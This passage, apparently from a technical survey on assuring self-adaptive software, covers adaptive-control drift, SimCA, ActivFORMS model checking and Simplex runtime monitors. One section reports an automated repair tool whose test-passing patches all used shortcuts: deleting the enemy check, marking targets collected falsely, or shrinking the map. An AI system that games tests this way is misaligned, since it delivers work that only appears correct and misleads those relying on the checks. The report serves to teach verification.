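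Their designer's model is a simple plant that responds gradually to its input. The simulated plant also contains a faster component that dies out quickly and that the model omits. The controller adjusts two parameters, one that multiplies the measured output and one that multiplies the target signal. The main runs came out as follows, with t in seconds:

| Target signal | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
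|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability observed |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | output appears to settle, then becomes unstable |
| 0 | 3 | output settles for a long time at a wrong value, then becomes unstable |

At 16.1 radians a second, or about 2.6 cycles a second, the plant's response lags half a cycle behind its input. A correction then arrives after the error has reversed and makes it larger. The stability proofs excluded this by requiring a lag of at most a quarter of a cycle at every frequency, a condition engineers call positive realness. According to Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), the small delays found in every physical system can make this condition fail.

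The slower failures are caused by parameter drift. The controller updates each parameter by multiplying the error by another signal in the loop and adding up the products over time. If both signals contain a sine wave of the same frequency, the products generally don't average out to zero, so the sum keeps growing and the parameter drifts. The output looks normal until the loop becomes unstable.

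Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output. Halving that disturbance makes the system last four times as long, but it still fails if the disturbance persists. A system can therefore pass a test that stops before the drift reaches the limit, even though it would fail later. This is more likely in a laboratory with smaller disturbances, because the drift is slower.

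The conclusion softened between versions. In an earlier report with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) wrote that the existing algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives to other methods of control unless someone cured these reactions. The 1985 article's conclusion is that the algorithms can be used where engineers can guarantee stability in some other way, for instance by switching to a backup controller known to be stable.

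The control theorist Karl Johan Åström offered another explanation in a commentary printed with the article. A constant target provides only enough information to determine one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two. The shop could have the same problem if other work also loads the database. At a steady 20 batches a second, a load of 40% could mean a gain of 2 with no other work, or a gain of 1 with other work adding 20 points. Small disturbances can then move the estimates along the line of pairs that fit. Åström recommends varying the target slowly and strongly enough to tell the parameters apart, or switching adaptation off when the data are uninformative.

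Rohrs and colleagues accept that such variation helps but warn that the tolerance it provides may be extremely small. They also point out that the sine waves that destabilised their controllers met the usual definition of an informative signal. Another drawback is that keeping a running service's estimates accurate requires somebody to disturb it while it is working well.

### Robust modifications

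Control theorists replied by changing the update rule. With a dead zone, the controller stops updating when the error is small enough to be noise. Projection keeps each parameter inside a range the designer sets in advance. The σ-modification adds a leak, which pulls every parameter towards zero at a rate σ.

The leak prevents drift. In the simulations in *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024), a controller without it keeps the output close to its target under a persistent disturbance while its four estimates grow without bound. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) gives a Lyapunov inequality for a simple loop with the leak. Let V be half the squared output plus half the squared estimation error divided by Γ, the speed of adaptation. Then

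dV/dt ≤ −min(c, σ)·V + σθ²/(2Γ) + d²/(2c)

where c is a controller setting, θ the unknown parameter and d the disturbance. When V is large, the first term outweighs the others and V falls. V therefore stays bounded under any bounded disturbance, which is more than the original proofs offered.

The leak reduces accuracy. With c, σ and Γ all equal to 1 and no disturbance, the inequality guarantees only that the output eventually comes within about |θ| of zero. Since θ is unknown, the engineer knows that a bound exists but not how large it is. With the leak, the estimate also no longer reliably approaches the true parameter.

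The other modifications need information in advance. Projection needs a range that contains the true parameter. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) combines a dead zone with normalisation, which scales the signals in the update rule, and proves that all signals stay bounded if the unmodelled dynamics satisfy a condition. To rely on this proof, the engineer must know something about the dynamics that the model leaves out.

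A full answer to the original counterexample took decades. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) describe most earlier replies as qualitative or local (holding only near certain conditions). They prove that projection keeps the loop bounded for any target signal, for simple plants with a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes the one Rohrs used. A thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, calls practically useful stability margins a long-standing open problem and offers a solution for linear plants that have constant properties and internal states the controller can measure.

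### Automated controller design for software

To apply these methods to software, an engineer starts with a measurable goal and a setting that affects it. Filieri and colleagues describe how the engineer then builds an equation linking the two, derives a controller from it, and analyses the loop for stability and robustness. If the analysis fails, the engineer goes back a step. Filieri and colleagues warn that controllers assembled by specialists through trial and error have only limited guarantees, because the interactions between the added parts are hard to predict.

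Several research groups have automated the work. In *SimCA*, Shevtsov, Weyns and Maggio (2019) review these methods and present their own. The earliest method they describe, the Push-Button Methodology of 2014, experiments on the software, fits a linear model and builds a controller. That controller has a broad set of guarantees but handles only one goal. A successor, AMOCS, chains several controllers, and each has a guarantee only if the one before it meets its goal. Later methods predict the software's behaviour and optimise over those predictions, which makes them more sensitive to model errors and frequent disturbances.

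SimCA builds one controller for each goal and combines their outputs with the simplex method, a standard procedure for optimising under linear constraints. Each controller uses the same loop as the shop. SimCA estimates the gain as α by trying out settings on the running software, then uses k = (1 − p)/α, where the designer chooses p between 0 and 1. If α is right, each step multiplies the error by p, so the output converges on its target without overshoot. If the true gain is m times α, each step multiplies the error by 1 − m(1 − p), and the loop stays stable as long as m is below 2/(1 − p). The true gain can therefore be almost five times the estimate with p = 0.6, and almost twenty times with p = 0.9. The output starts to overshoot when m exceeds half the stability limit.

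Shevtsov and colleagues tested an extended version of SimCA on a simulated underwater vehicle with five sensors that differed in speed, accuracy and energy use. The vehicle had to scan at least 100 km in ten hours, as accurately as possible, within an energy budget. During the mission they changed the budget twice, raised one sensor's consumption from 170 to 190 joules a second and disabled another. Over 50 runs with p = 0.6, the vehicle scanned 121.3 km on average, met the final budget of 5.1 megajoules and measured with 89.94% accuracy.

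These runs confirm that the loop works well inside its margin, but they hardly test the margin, because the random variation in the sensors was at most 10% and the theory allows errors of several hundred per cent. For p = 0.9, the paper's formula for settling time gives about 37 steps. Shevtsov and colleagues scale this down to about 16 because the target changed by only 0.44 metres a second, but in a linear loop the time to remove 98% of the error doesn't depend on the size of the change. After 16 steps, almost a fifth of the error remains.

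The second test used a simulator of DeltaIoT, a network of battery-powered sensors on a university campus in Leuven. The goal was to lose at most 5% of data packets over 12 hours while using as little energy as possible. SimCA lost 4.2% and used 16.6 coulombs of charge on average. A common industrial setting, in which every device transmits at full power over all available links, lost 2.9% and used 41.4 coulombs. When the limit was 2%, SimCA lost 1.3% and used 19.5 coulombs, while the industrial setting exceeded the limit.

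ActivFORMS, another method that checks each option against a model before choosing, also met both limits. It lost 1.8% and used 20.9 coulombs under the stricter limit. At the 5% limit, ActivFORMS and SimCA performed about equally, and the paper gives two different energy figures for SimCA, 16.6 and 17.5 coulombs, so the comparison doesn't clearly favour either method.

### What does not carry over easily

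Software often has only separate configurations to choose from, whereas a physical controller can adjust a setting continuously. If the shop could add indexing work only in units of 30 percentage points, the controller could not hold a target of 40% and would switch between 30% and 60% indefinitely. SimCA avoids this in the underwater vehicle by using several sensors in turn within each period, so that the controller adjusts the share of time each one gets. Time-sharing would not work for two checkout procedures, because each switch would happen while some orders were partway through.

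Changing goals cause a different problem, because switching between controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Suppose the shop tracks two errors, a for response time and b for energy. At each step, the first controller replaces a with 2b and sets b to zero, while the second replaces b with 2a and sets a to zero. Either controller alone removes both errors within two steps. But if the managing system alternates between them, starting with the first controller and b = 1, the non-zero error doubles at every step. Guaranteeing stability therefore requires a condition on how often, or in what order, the system may switch, in addition to a guarantee for each controller.

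SimCA accepts new goals during operation if designers anticipated them and the system can satisfy them all together. Its guarantees apply only after it has built the controllers. When the experimenters added a limit on packets lost to full queues in DeltaIoT, SimCA spent ten adaptation steps building a model for it. Each step covers about 80 minutes of simulated time, so the new goal had no guarantee for about 13 hours. Queue loss then fell from about 11% of packets to 0.06%. Shevtsov and colleagues exclude changes to the software's architecture from SimCA's scope and advise against using it where behaviour changes drastically, because rebuilding the models takes substantial resources.

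The hardest requirement to meet is the equation itself. According to Filieri and colleagues, the two main obstacles are that software is hard to describe in a form suitable for controller design and that engineering methods treat controllability as an afterthought. A server's response time shows why a linear model can fail. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second. In a standard queueing model, it answers in 20 milliseconds on average when 50 requests arrive per second, and one extra request per second adds 0.4 milliseconds. At 90 requests a second, one extra adds about 11 milliseconds. This effect, the gain, is about 27 times as large as before, which exceeds even the twentyfold margin of a loop with p = 0.9. SimCA updates its model during operation and can restart identification after a critical change, but it has to do so before the queue grows out of control.

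The same conditions apply to controllers that learn, which have many more parameters than a single gain. An engineer can train a neural network as the controller and a second network as a candidate Lyapunov function, then use a solver to search for states in which the candidate fails to decrease. If the solver proves that there are no such states in a region the loop cannot leave, the loop is stable there for those weights and that model of the plant. Further learning changes the weights, so the proof no longer applies unless the update rule preserves the condition.

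A less ambitious design keeps a conventional controller and lets an algorithm choose its settings. *A Hybrid Approach Combining Control Theory and AI for Engineering Self-Adaptive Systems* (2020) uses evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly vary and select candidate settings, to reduce overshoot and the error that remains after settling. An engineer can restrict such a search to settings for which a guarantee has been proved. If the shop's gain is positive and never exceeds 5, and changes take effect at once, no value of k between 0 and 0.4 can make the error grow. This holds however often the algorithm changes k within that range, and regardless of what it has learned.

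## Model checking before and during operation

Model checking suits software that has no useful equation to which control theory can be applied. An engineer models the software as a set of possible states and the permitted steps between them, writes the requirement in a formal notation, and runs a program that examines every state the model can reach. If a run of the model breaks the requirement, the program usually prints that run as a counterexample.

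Engineers have three things to check in a self-adaptive system. The managing system's logic may be faulty; for example, it may make a plan and never carry it out. A configuration it chooses may miss a requirement. The change from one configuration to another may also cause harm, even when both are sound, as with the order in progress when the shop swapped its checkout procedure. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self Adaptive Systems* likewise separates criteria for the managed system from those for the adaptation process, and states that required properties must hold before, during and after a change.

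### Checking the loop's own logic

Suppose an engineer models the shop's MAPE-K loop as four state machines, one each for monitoring, analysis, planning and execution. Each waits for a signal from the one before it. The execution machine asks the cloud provider for a new server and waits for confirmation, and the monitoring machine waits for the execution machine to finish before starting another round. If the provider fails to start the server and sends no reply, all four machines wait forever. This is a deadlock, and a model checker will find it if the model includes the possibility that the provider doesn't reply. The engineer can then add a 60-second timeout and repeat the check.

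A model with timeouts needs clocks, which a timed automaton adds to a finite state machine. Conditions on the clocks determine when a step may or must happen. *ActivFORMS* (Weyns and Iftikhar, 2019) provides reusable timed automata for the four parts of the loop and twelve kinds of property to check with the Uppaal tool. These include freedom from deadlock and the requirement that the executor eventually carries out every step the planner has put in a plan.

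That second property is a liveness property. A runtime monitor can never establish that a system has violated a liveness property, but a model checker can establish that a model of the system has. A finite model can run forever only by revisiting states, so the checker looks for a cycle in which the planned step never happens, or for a dead end reached before that step.

The loop also exchanges signals with sensors, the managed system and other tools, and the engineer must write simple stand-ins, called stubs, for them. In the wireless sensor network that Weyns and Iftikhar use as a test system, one stub raises packet loss by 20 percentage points, which should cause the loop to adapt, and another weakens a radio link by 5 decibels, which should not. The guarantee covers only the behaviour that the stubs produce. If the stub for the shop's cloud provider always replies, Uppaal will report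 no deadlock even though the real loop can still hang. One of the twelve kinds of property is whether the model can reach a given location. Checking it can reveal paths that the stubs never exercise, but not behaviour missing from the model.

These models are small. For the sensor network, Uppaal explored between 731 and 3,158 states per property and took 1.55 seconds on average, which is fast enough for checking before launch.

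Engineers normally write the loop's program by hand from the verified model, which can introduce errors. ActivFORMS avoids this step by running the verified model directly on a virtual machine. The guarantee depends on that virtual machine, which Weyns and Iftikhar tested extensively but did not prove correct.

Loops that are each correct can still interfere with one another. If one of the shop's loops adds servers when responses slow down and another removes servers to save energy, the two could undo each other's work indefinitely. In *Modeling and Analyzing MAPE-K Feedback Loops for Self-adaptation*, Arcaini, Riccobene and Scandurra look for such interference at the design stage, using Abstract State Machines, a notation in which several agents act in parallel on shared data. Their example is a row of traffic cameras that form groups to follow a jam. One loop changes the groups as the jam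 moves, and another deals with cameras that have failed.

In this notation, two updates conflict if they give the same item of data different values in the same step, for example if one loop adds a camera to a group while the other removes it. A search for such conflicts would miss the problem between the shop's two loops if they acted in alternate steps, so the shop's engineers would also need to check a property such as "while the load is constant, the number of servers eventually stops changing".

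### Checking configurations with fresh measurements

Engineers can check the loop's logic before launch, but they rarely know then how reliable an outside service will be in a given week. Runtime quantitative verification, which Radu Calinescu and others described in 2011, postpones this part of the check until the system has measurements. The managing system repeats four steps:

1. It observes the system and its surroundings, for example by counting how many calls to a service succeed.
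2. It updates the probabilities in a Markov model, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present state.
3. A model checker works out, for each available configuration, whether the model meets a probabilistic requirement.
4. The managing system applies a configuration that passes, often the cheapest one.

In *An Introduction to Self-Adaptive Systems*, Weyns describes a health-assistance system that relies on outside providers for medical analysis, medication and alarms. A feedback loop tracks each provider's failure rate and cost, then selects the cheapest combination of providers that keeps the average failure rate below a threshold. A method called ENTRUST also puts the results of model checking into an assurance case.

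The online shop might use the same procedure when it asks an outside service for a delivery price. Each request gets two independent attempts, and the probability that both fail may be at most 0.001. The Markov model has four states: first attempt, second attempt, price received and request failed. Let p be the probability that an attempt succeeds, and let f<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>2</sub> be the probabilities of ending in failure from the first and second attempts. The model checker solves two equations:

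f<sub>2</sub> = 1 − p

f<sub>1</sub> = (1 − p)·f<sub>2</sub> = (1 − p)²

If the monitor's estimate of p is 0.97, then f<sub>1</sub> is 0.03², or 0.0009, and the configuration passes.

But 0.97 is only an estimate, and although the model checker's arithmetic is exact, its result is no more certain than that estimate. If the estimate comes from 1,000 trials, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.959 to 0.981, so the failure probability could be anywhere between about 0.0004 and 0.0017. The measurements therefore do not establish that the service meets the requirement.

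Accounting for the interval can change which configuration the system should choose. Suppose the shop can also use a second provider, B, which succeeded in 990 of 1,000 trials and charges two cents per call. The first provider, A, charges one cent.

| First and second attempt | Estimated failure probability | Upper end of the range | Average cost in cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 0.0009 | 0.0017 | 1.03 |
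| A, then B | 0.0003 | 0.0007 | 1.06 |
| B, then B | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 2.02 |

A managing system that uses only the estimates will choose A twice. One that requires the upper end of the range to pass will use B for the second attempt, which costs an extra 0.03 cents per request. According to Weyns and Iftikhar, the 2017 method ProEva similarly uses ranges instead of single figures for the rates in a Markov model.

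The shop could also collect more data. To pass with provider A alone, the interval must exclude success rates below about 0.968, which takes some 42,000 trials if the estimate stays at 0.97. At one call every two seconds, that is almost a day of measurements. A's reliability may change during that day, which would make the older results out of date. Using only recent results reduces this risk but widens the interval, and more computing power doesn't remove that trade-off.

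### State explosion and the time available

Model checking is limited by state explosion, the rapid growth in a model's states as engineers add parts and variables. Stevens and Bagheri (2020), in *Reducing Run-Time Adaptation Space via Analysis of Possible Utility Bounds*, give the example of an audio-streaming system with one or two publishers, which send out the audio, and one or two relays, which pass it on. The system has 16 configurations if the model also records whether new publishers and relays are still starting up. Its environment can contain 0 to 50 subscribers and 0 to 10 audio sources, which makes 561 possible environments and 8,976 combinations of environment and configuration. A planner that looks five steps ahead has to search 44,880 states for the best adaptation.

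Much of this work is avoidable. Earlier methods dropped configurations that the system cannot reach from its present one, leaving at most four adaptations to consider at each step in the example. Thallium, the tool that Stevens and Bagheri built, also drops adaptations that cannot help within the expected range of conditions. If one relay can handle 1,000 connections and there will never be more than 50 subscribers and 10 sources, a second relay only adds cost. If those limits turned out to be wrong and 2,000 people subscribed, the system would need the option that Thallium had removed.

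*Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self Adaptive Systems* points out that waiting until run time also shrinks the problem, because many variables then have known values. If the streaming system currently has 32 subscribers and four sources, the checker can ignore the other 560 possible surroundings for the present step. The result covers only those values, so the managing system has to repeat the check when they change. Esterle and colleagues suggest another combination, in which model checkers and similar tools handle systems up to a certain size and engineers prove theorems that extend the result to larger ones.

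A check made during operation must finish while its answer still applies to the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Embedding Verification Awareness in Self-Repairing Systems* (2019), a report on work at the University of Tulsa, contains measurements comparing four adaptations of a small program. The program moves a traveller across a grid to collect targets, avoid enemies and keep its fuel within limits.

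PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic models, took 2.0 to 2.5 seconds to check three requirements and raised the processor load by more than 60 percentage points. Uppaal took less than half a second on a simplified model and added hardly any load. On the full model, Uppaal ran out of memory for three of the four adaptations, after about a minute on average. For the fourth, it finished only in runs where the traveller broke the fuel limit and the model deadlocked.

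Uppaal could therefore use only the simplified model during operation. Simplification needs its own justification, because a model that leaves out the cause of a failure will pass the check. The program was also tiny. A larger system would probably take longer, but these times are little help in estimating how much longer.

### Statistical model checking and ActivFORMS

A checker can also use statistical model checking, which simulates the model many times instead of searching all its states. It counts how often the requirement fails and estimates the probability of failure, with a margin of error and a confidence level. This needs little memory because the checker follows one run at a time, and the number of runs needed does not depend on the number of states.

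The number of runs depends heavily on the margin. ln(2/α)/(2ε²) runs are enough for a margin of ε with confidence 1 − α, by Hoeffding's inequality. A margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence takes 738 runs, and a margin of one point takes 18,445, which is 25 times as many. Uppaal's statistical version uses a more efficient rule, but Weyns and Iftikhar measured almost the same ratio in the time a check took, which was 8.4 milliseconds with the wide margin and 204 with the narrow one. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% with the wide margin increased the time to only 14.5 milliseconds.

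They tested ActivFORMS on the physical version of DeltaIoT, the campus sensor network whose simulator Shevtsov and colleagues used for SimCA. It has 15 wireless devices, some of which send their packets through others to reach a central gateway. The managing system sets each device's transmission power and decides how to split packets between routes. Six possible splits at each of three devices give 216 configurations. The goals were to lose at most 10% of packets on average over 12 hours and to minimise energy use. The network adapted every 9.5 minutes, and checking could take at most eight minutes.

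ActivFORMS estimated packet loss to within one percentage point at 90% confidence. Weyns and Iftikhar compared it with runtime quantitative verification in PRISM, and with the common practice of sending every packet at full power over all routes. Each method ran for 12 hours:

| Method | Average packet loss | Energy in coulombs | Average time to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full power, all routes | 2.6% | 17.2 | none |
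| Quantitative verification with PRISM | 6.1% | 13.3 | 480 seconds |
| ActivFORMS | 4.9% | 12.5 | 37 seconds |

All three met the packet-loss goal, and ActivFORMS used 27% less energy than full power. PRISM checked only about eight of the 216 configurations, in random order, before time ran out, yet choosing from that small sample used only 6% more energy than ActivFORMS. Checking every configuration therefore brought a modest benefit in this network, but the result could be quite different where good configurations are rare.

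The confidence level applies to each estimate separately. At 90%, about 22 of the 216 estimates could be wrong by more than one percentage point. The managing system picks the configuration that uses the least energy among those with an estimated loss below 10%, and this favours configurations whose loss the simulation has underestimated. In one decision that Weyns and Iftikhar describe, the chosen configuration had an estimated loss of 9.5%, so an underestimate of one point would have meant the true loss was over the limit. Such errors can partly cancel out over a 12-hour average, but they would matter more if the limit applied to every cycle.

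Larger networks require a compromise between speed and precision. With 20 devices, checking all 1,296 configurations would take about 3.6 minutes. With 25 devices, there are 7,776 configurations and checking them all would take 26 minutes, but only eight are available. Weyns and Iftikhar reduce the time to 6.5 minutes by widening the margin for packet loss from one percentage point to five and accepting less precise energy estimates. They call the results slightly less accurate, but five points is half of the permitted 10% loss, so a configuration with an estimated loss of 9% could lose 14%.

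Rare failures are harder to check by simulation. Distinguishing a failure probability of 0.0009 from the shop's limit of 0.001 requires a margin of error of about 0.0001, which takes several hundred thousand runs per configuration even with an efficient rule. An exact calculation on the four-state model takes almost no time. Weyns and Iftikhar say their implementation does not support rare events. They also require that conditions change much more slowly than the system adapts, and that engineers know or can determine the probability distributions of the uncertain quantities.

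ActivFORMS requires designers to specify in advance a failsafe strategy for when no configuration passes or time runs out. DeltaIoT uses the best configuration that has passed so far or, if none has, sends everything at full power over all routes. Before launch, Uppaal can check that the loop can reach the failsafe strategy, but it cannot check that full power will keep losses below 10% in bad conditions.

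### Replacing parts of a running system

Switching to a configuration can be dangerous even if the configuration passes every check. A widely used precaution, which Jeff Kramer and Jeff Magee published in 1990, is to replace a component only when it is quiescent, meaning that no activity is under way in it. For the shop's checkout, the managing system would hold new orders, let the current ones finish, swap the component and then release the held orders.

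A busy component may never become idle unless something holds back new work, so engineers should check that the update eventually happens, which is a liveness property. Weyns and Iftikhar mention a 2016 technique that automatically generates a controller that guides the system into a state where the update is safe and guarantees that the update eventually takes place.

The hot-swap problem that Esterle and colleagues describe remains even when the system is idle, because the system may be in an internal state that nobody tested the new component with. Suppose the shop's old checkout reserves stock for a customer and releases it after 30 minutes if the customer hasn't ordered. When the managing system swaps the checkout, no order is in progress, but the stock component still holds some reservations. If the new checkout has no record of them, it never releases them, and the shop cannot sell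 those goods.

If a model is finite, a model checker can list every idle state that the old version can reach, convert each into the new version's format, and check the new version from there. Tests, by contrast, cannot cover every moment at which a swap might happen. The model checker would find the forgotten reservations if the model included them. This method works only if the engineers have modelled both versions and the conversion between them, and if the models are small enough to search.

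ActivFORMS applies quiescence to the managing system. When an operator loads a new version of the loop, the update manager holds off until all four parts are waiting for a signal. The virtual machine stops the old loop, saves its state and queues incoming signals. It then loads the new loop, copies the matching variables across, restarts and processes the queued signals. Weyns and Iftikhar accept that transferring state and handling delayed messages generally require human judgement, so designers must program both for each system.

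In a test of ActivFORMS on DeltaIoT, a limit on delays was added after 12 hours of operation. The average delay fell from 18.6% of a cycle until it was too small to measure, while packet loss rose from 5.8% to 7.1%. Adaptation time almost doubled, from 24 to 46 seconds. This is evidence that the feedback loop can take on a new goal without redeployment. The test doesn't cover swapping parts of the managed system, because ActivFORMS assumes that the managed system already has a way to make consistent changes.

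### What survives a repair

Rechecking everything after each repair may take too long, so it helps to know which earlier results still hold. The shop's proof that no order leads to two charges relies on the payment routine and on no other code calling the card company. The proof therefore still holds after a repair to the product display that adds no such call. If a repair changes the routine's ledger lookup, the engineers must redo the part of the proof that concerns the ledger.

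The method in the Air Force Research Laboratory report automates this kind of comparison. It records the conditions that the original verification of each requirement relied on, finds those that a planned repair would change, and estimates the risk that the old verification no longer applies. For the traveller program, this took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds per adaptation.

One adaptation passed in all 100 runs of PRISM and all 100 runs of Uppaal on the simplified model, but the method gave it a poor score because it affected several conditions of the original verification. The two results are compatible because a change can invalidate a proof without breaking the requirement. A system that followed the score would reject a change that both model checkers had accepted, just as a conservative checker rejects some safe programs. The score is only an estimate of risk, so a good score does not guarantee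 that the requirement still holds.

The same project showed why repairs written by a program need to be checked against the requirements. The team gave the traveller program to Darjeeling, an automatic repair tool that searches for changes that make failing tests pass. Of the 356 patches the researchers examined, 138 passed all seven tests. All 138 used one of three shortcuts. Some deleted the check for enemies, some marked a target as collected although the traveller had never reached it, and others deleted one coordinate from the map, which put the enemies where the traveller could avoid them by leaving the map.

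A model checker would catch the first shortcut by checking that the traveller never enters an enemy's square. It would catch the second only if the requirement defined "collected" by the traveller's position, because the patch would satisfy a requirement that used the program's own record of collected targets. The third patch changes the world that the program is supposed to handle, so a check that took its map from the repaired program would use the wrong surroundings.

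### Wrong numbers and wrong models

Measurements during operation can correct a model's parameter values. Doubt about these values is called parametric uncertainty, and more data usually reduces it. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form of the model, such as which states it contains and which events depend on one another. A model checker cannot reveal a wrong structure, because it takes the model as given.

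The delivery-price example assumes that the two attempts are independent. Suppose instead that provider A is completely down 1% of the time and that each attempt fails with probability 0.0202 the rest of the time. The overall success rate is still 0.97, so the monitor's estimate is correct. But during an outage both attempts fail, and the true probability of losing a request is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0202² ≈ 0.0104

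This is more than ten times the limit. Another million trials would narrow the interval around 0.97 and increase the statistical confidence in the model checker's result that the configuration passes.

Weyns and Iftikhar limit their method to uncertain parameters and say that the quality of its choices depends on the quality of its models. DeltaIoT also relies on a structural assumption, that the signal quality on each link rises linearly with transmission power. Engineers fitted these lines in field experiments before launch, and the running system measures interference and adjusts the power settings accordingly. If new equipment near a device made this relationship nonlinear, new interference measurements would not correct the model.

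Esterle and colleagues describe a related problem in software that learns which combination of components suits which conditions. Its designers may not know which features of the environment affect performance. A model with no variable for a relevant feature will average over it, as the shop's model averages over outages.

Weyns and Iftikhar therefore call for tests or simulations of the whole system to complement the model checks. The managing system can also compare the model's predictions with what happens. In 1,000 requests, the shop's model predicts about one double failure, but the outages would cause about ten. Such a gap would show that the model is wrong, but not what the error is.

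This comparison works only for configurations that the system has used. If the shop has always called provider A twice, it has no record of how often A and B fail together. The two providers might run in the same data centre and go down at the same time, in which case the 0.0003 calculated for "A, then B" would be far too low. The error would show up only after the managing system had switched.

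## Verified monitors and fallback controllers

Engineers have to repeat model checking as adaptive software changes, but they can guarantee some safety properties without analysing that software. They verify a simple fallback controller and a runtime monitor that switches to it in time to prevent a violation. The adaptive software can then change in any way, as long as it cannot interfere with the monitor or the fallback controller.

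Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Lui Sha, one of the paper's co-authors, who developed it for control systems. It is still a standard proposal, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends it as the run-time safeguard for vehicles and robots that rely on large AI models.

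### Recoverable states

A monitor that waits for the safety property to fail is too late. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no controller can stop it. The monitor therefore has to keep the system inside a smaller set of states, called the recoverable set R, which meets two conditions:

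- Every state in R satisfies the safety property.
- If the system is in R and the fallback controller acts, the next state is also in R.

At each step the adaptive controller proposes an action, and the monitor predicts the state that would follow. If that state is in R, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback controller acts.

If the system starts in R, it is still in R after each step, either because the monitor checked the proposed action or because of the second condition. By induction, as with the shop's payment rule, the system never leaves R, so it never breaks the safety property.

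The proof doesn't depend on how the adaptive controller chooses its actions. It holds if the controller is a neural network that has retrained itself, and even if an attacker has replaced it. Hobbs and colleagues point out that changing the adaptive controller doesn't require repeating the verification, but they regard the method as extra protection and still want some confidence in the controller itself.

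### A braking example

A self-driving car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. A learned controller is driving, and the fallback controller brakes in a straight line. The brakes respond 0.5 seconds after the monitor intervenes and then slow the car by 5 m/s². The stopping distance is

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 m

The fallback must therefore take over at 50 m or earlier. In general, a car at distance d and speed v is in R if d is at least 0.5v + v²/10. Once the fallback has taken over, each metre the car travels reduces both the distance to the obstacle and the distance still needed to stop by one metre. The difference between them stays constant, so a car that has enough room to stop when the fallback takes over will still have enough as it brakes.

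The monitor must also allow for the time between its checks. If it checks ten times a second, the car covers 2 m between checks. At 51 m the car is still in R, but at the next check it is at 49 m and can no longer stop in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common remedy, shrinking R by a margin based on the length of a time step and how fast the state can change. In this example the margin is 2 m, so the monitor would intervene below 52 m.

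Even this margin is based on the car holding its speed until the brakes respond. If it keeps accelerating at 2 m/s² during the half-second delay, it needs about 54 m to stop.

On a wet road, the car may brake at only 3 m/s². Stopping then takes 10 + 400/6, or about 77 m, so a monitor that still takes over at 50 m lets the car hit the obstacle at about 45 km/h. The proof is still correct, but its guarantee doesn't apply here because it assumes the car brakes at 5 m/s².

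### Finding the recoverable set

A single formula describes R for the car, but for systems with many variables, calculating the set in advance takes too much computation to be practical. Approximate methods often find only part of the set, which is safe but makes the monitor intervene earlier than necessary.

Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which the monitor simulates the fallback controller during operation. It checks that the simulated system stays within its limits and ends in a state known to be safe indefinitely, such as standing still for a car or circling in clear airspace for an aeroplane. Engineers can adapt this method to new conditions by changing the simulation's parameters, but its predictions become less accurate as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer. Finding R is still difficult, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from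 Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that this difficulty limits how well the switching logic can work.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) removes the need to verify the fallback controller. The monitor stores a sequence of commands that it has already verified as permanently safe, such as "brake until stationary". It replaces this sequence only when it can verify a new one, and otherwise carries out the stored commands. The safety theorem holds whatever either controller outputs, provided that the first sequence is safe and the monitor never accepts an unsafe one. Verification can then focus entirely on the monitor and its physical model.

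### Shields and gradual filters

Shielding applies the same idea to a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two positions for the shield. A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, while one placed after the agent replaces the chosen action only if that action is unsafe.

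The designers can decide which actions are safe by treating the problem as a game. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the agent has some strategy that keeps it safe whatever the environment does. These states serve as R, although the designers don't have to choose a particular fallback controller in advance.

The shield depends on a model of the environment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates this model from a simulated grid world and computes the shield once, before training. In one test world the agent must avoid lava on slippery ground. Another contains an adversary the agent must avoid, and the shield is computed for an adversary that makes the worst possible moves. If the ground later became more slippery than the model allows, the shield would be wrong in the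 same way as the dry-road monitor.

The agent can slip, so the tool lets designers set a risk threshold, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose a shield permits any action with at most a 1% chance of leading to lava. An agent that takes 100 actions at that limit has about a 63% chance of ending up in the lava.

Switching abruptly between controllers can wear out actuators and alarm passengers. Hobbs and colleagues describe a gradual filter, which selects the permitted action closest to the one the adaptive controller requested. For the car, ignoring the braking delay, the spare distance is h = d − v²/10. One possible filter requires that h never shrink faster than h metres per second. At 20 m/s and 60 m from the obstacle, h is 20 and the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At the same speed but 50 m away, it would have to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 m it would have to brake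 fully. The filter intervenes more smoothly than a switch at 40 m would, but it starts earlier.

### Conditions for the guarantee

The guarantee for the car depends on five assumptions:

- **Correct sensing.** The monitor measures speed and distance accurately and misses no obstacle.
- **A valid physical model.** The car brakes at least as hard as the model predicts.
- **Timely switching.** The monitor and fallback controller run in every control cycle and finish in time.
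- **An available safe state.** The car is safe once it has stopped.
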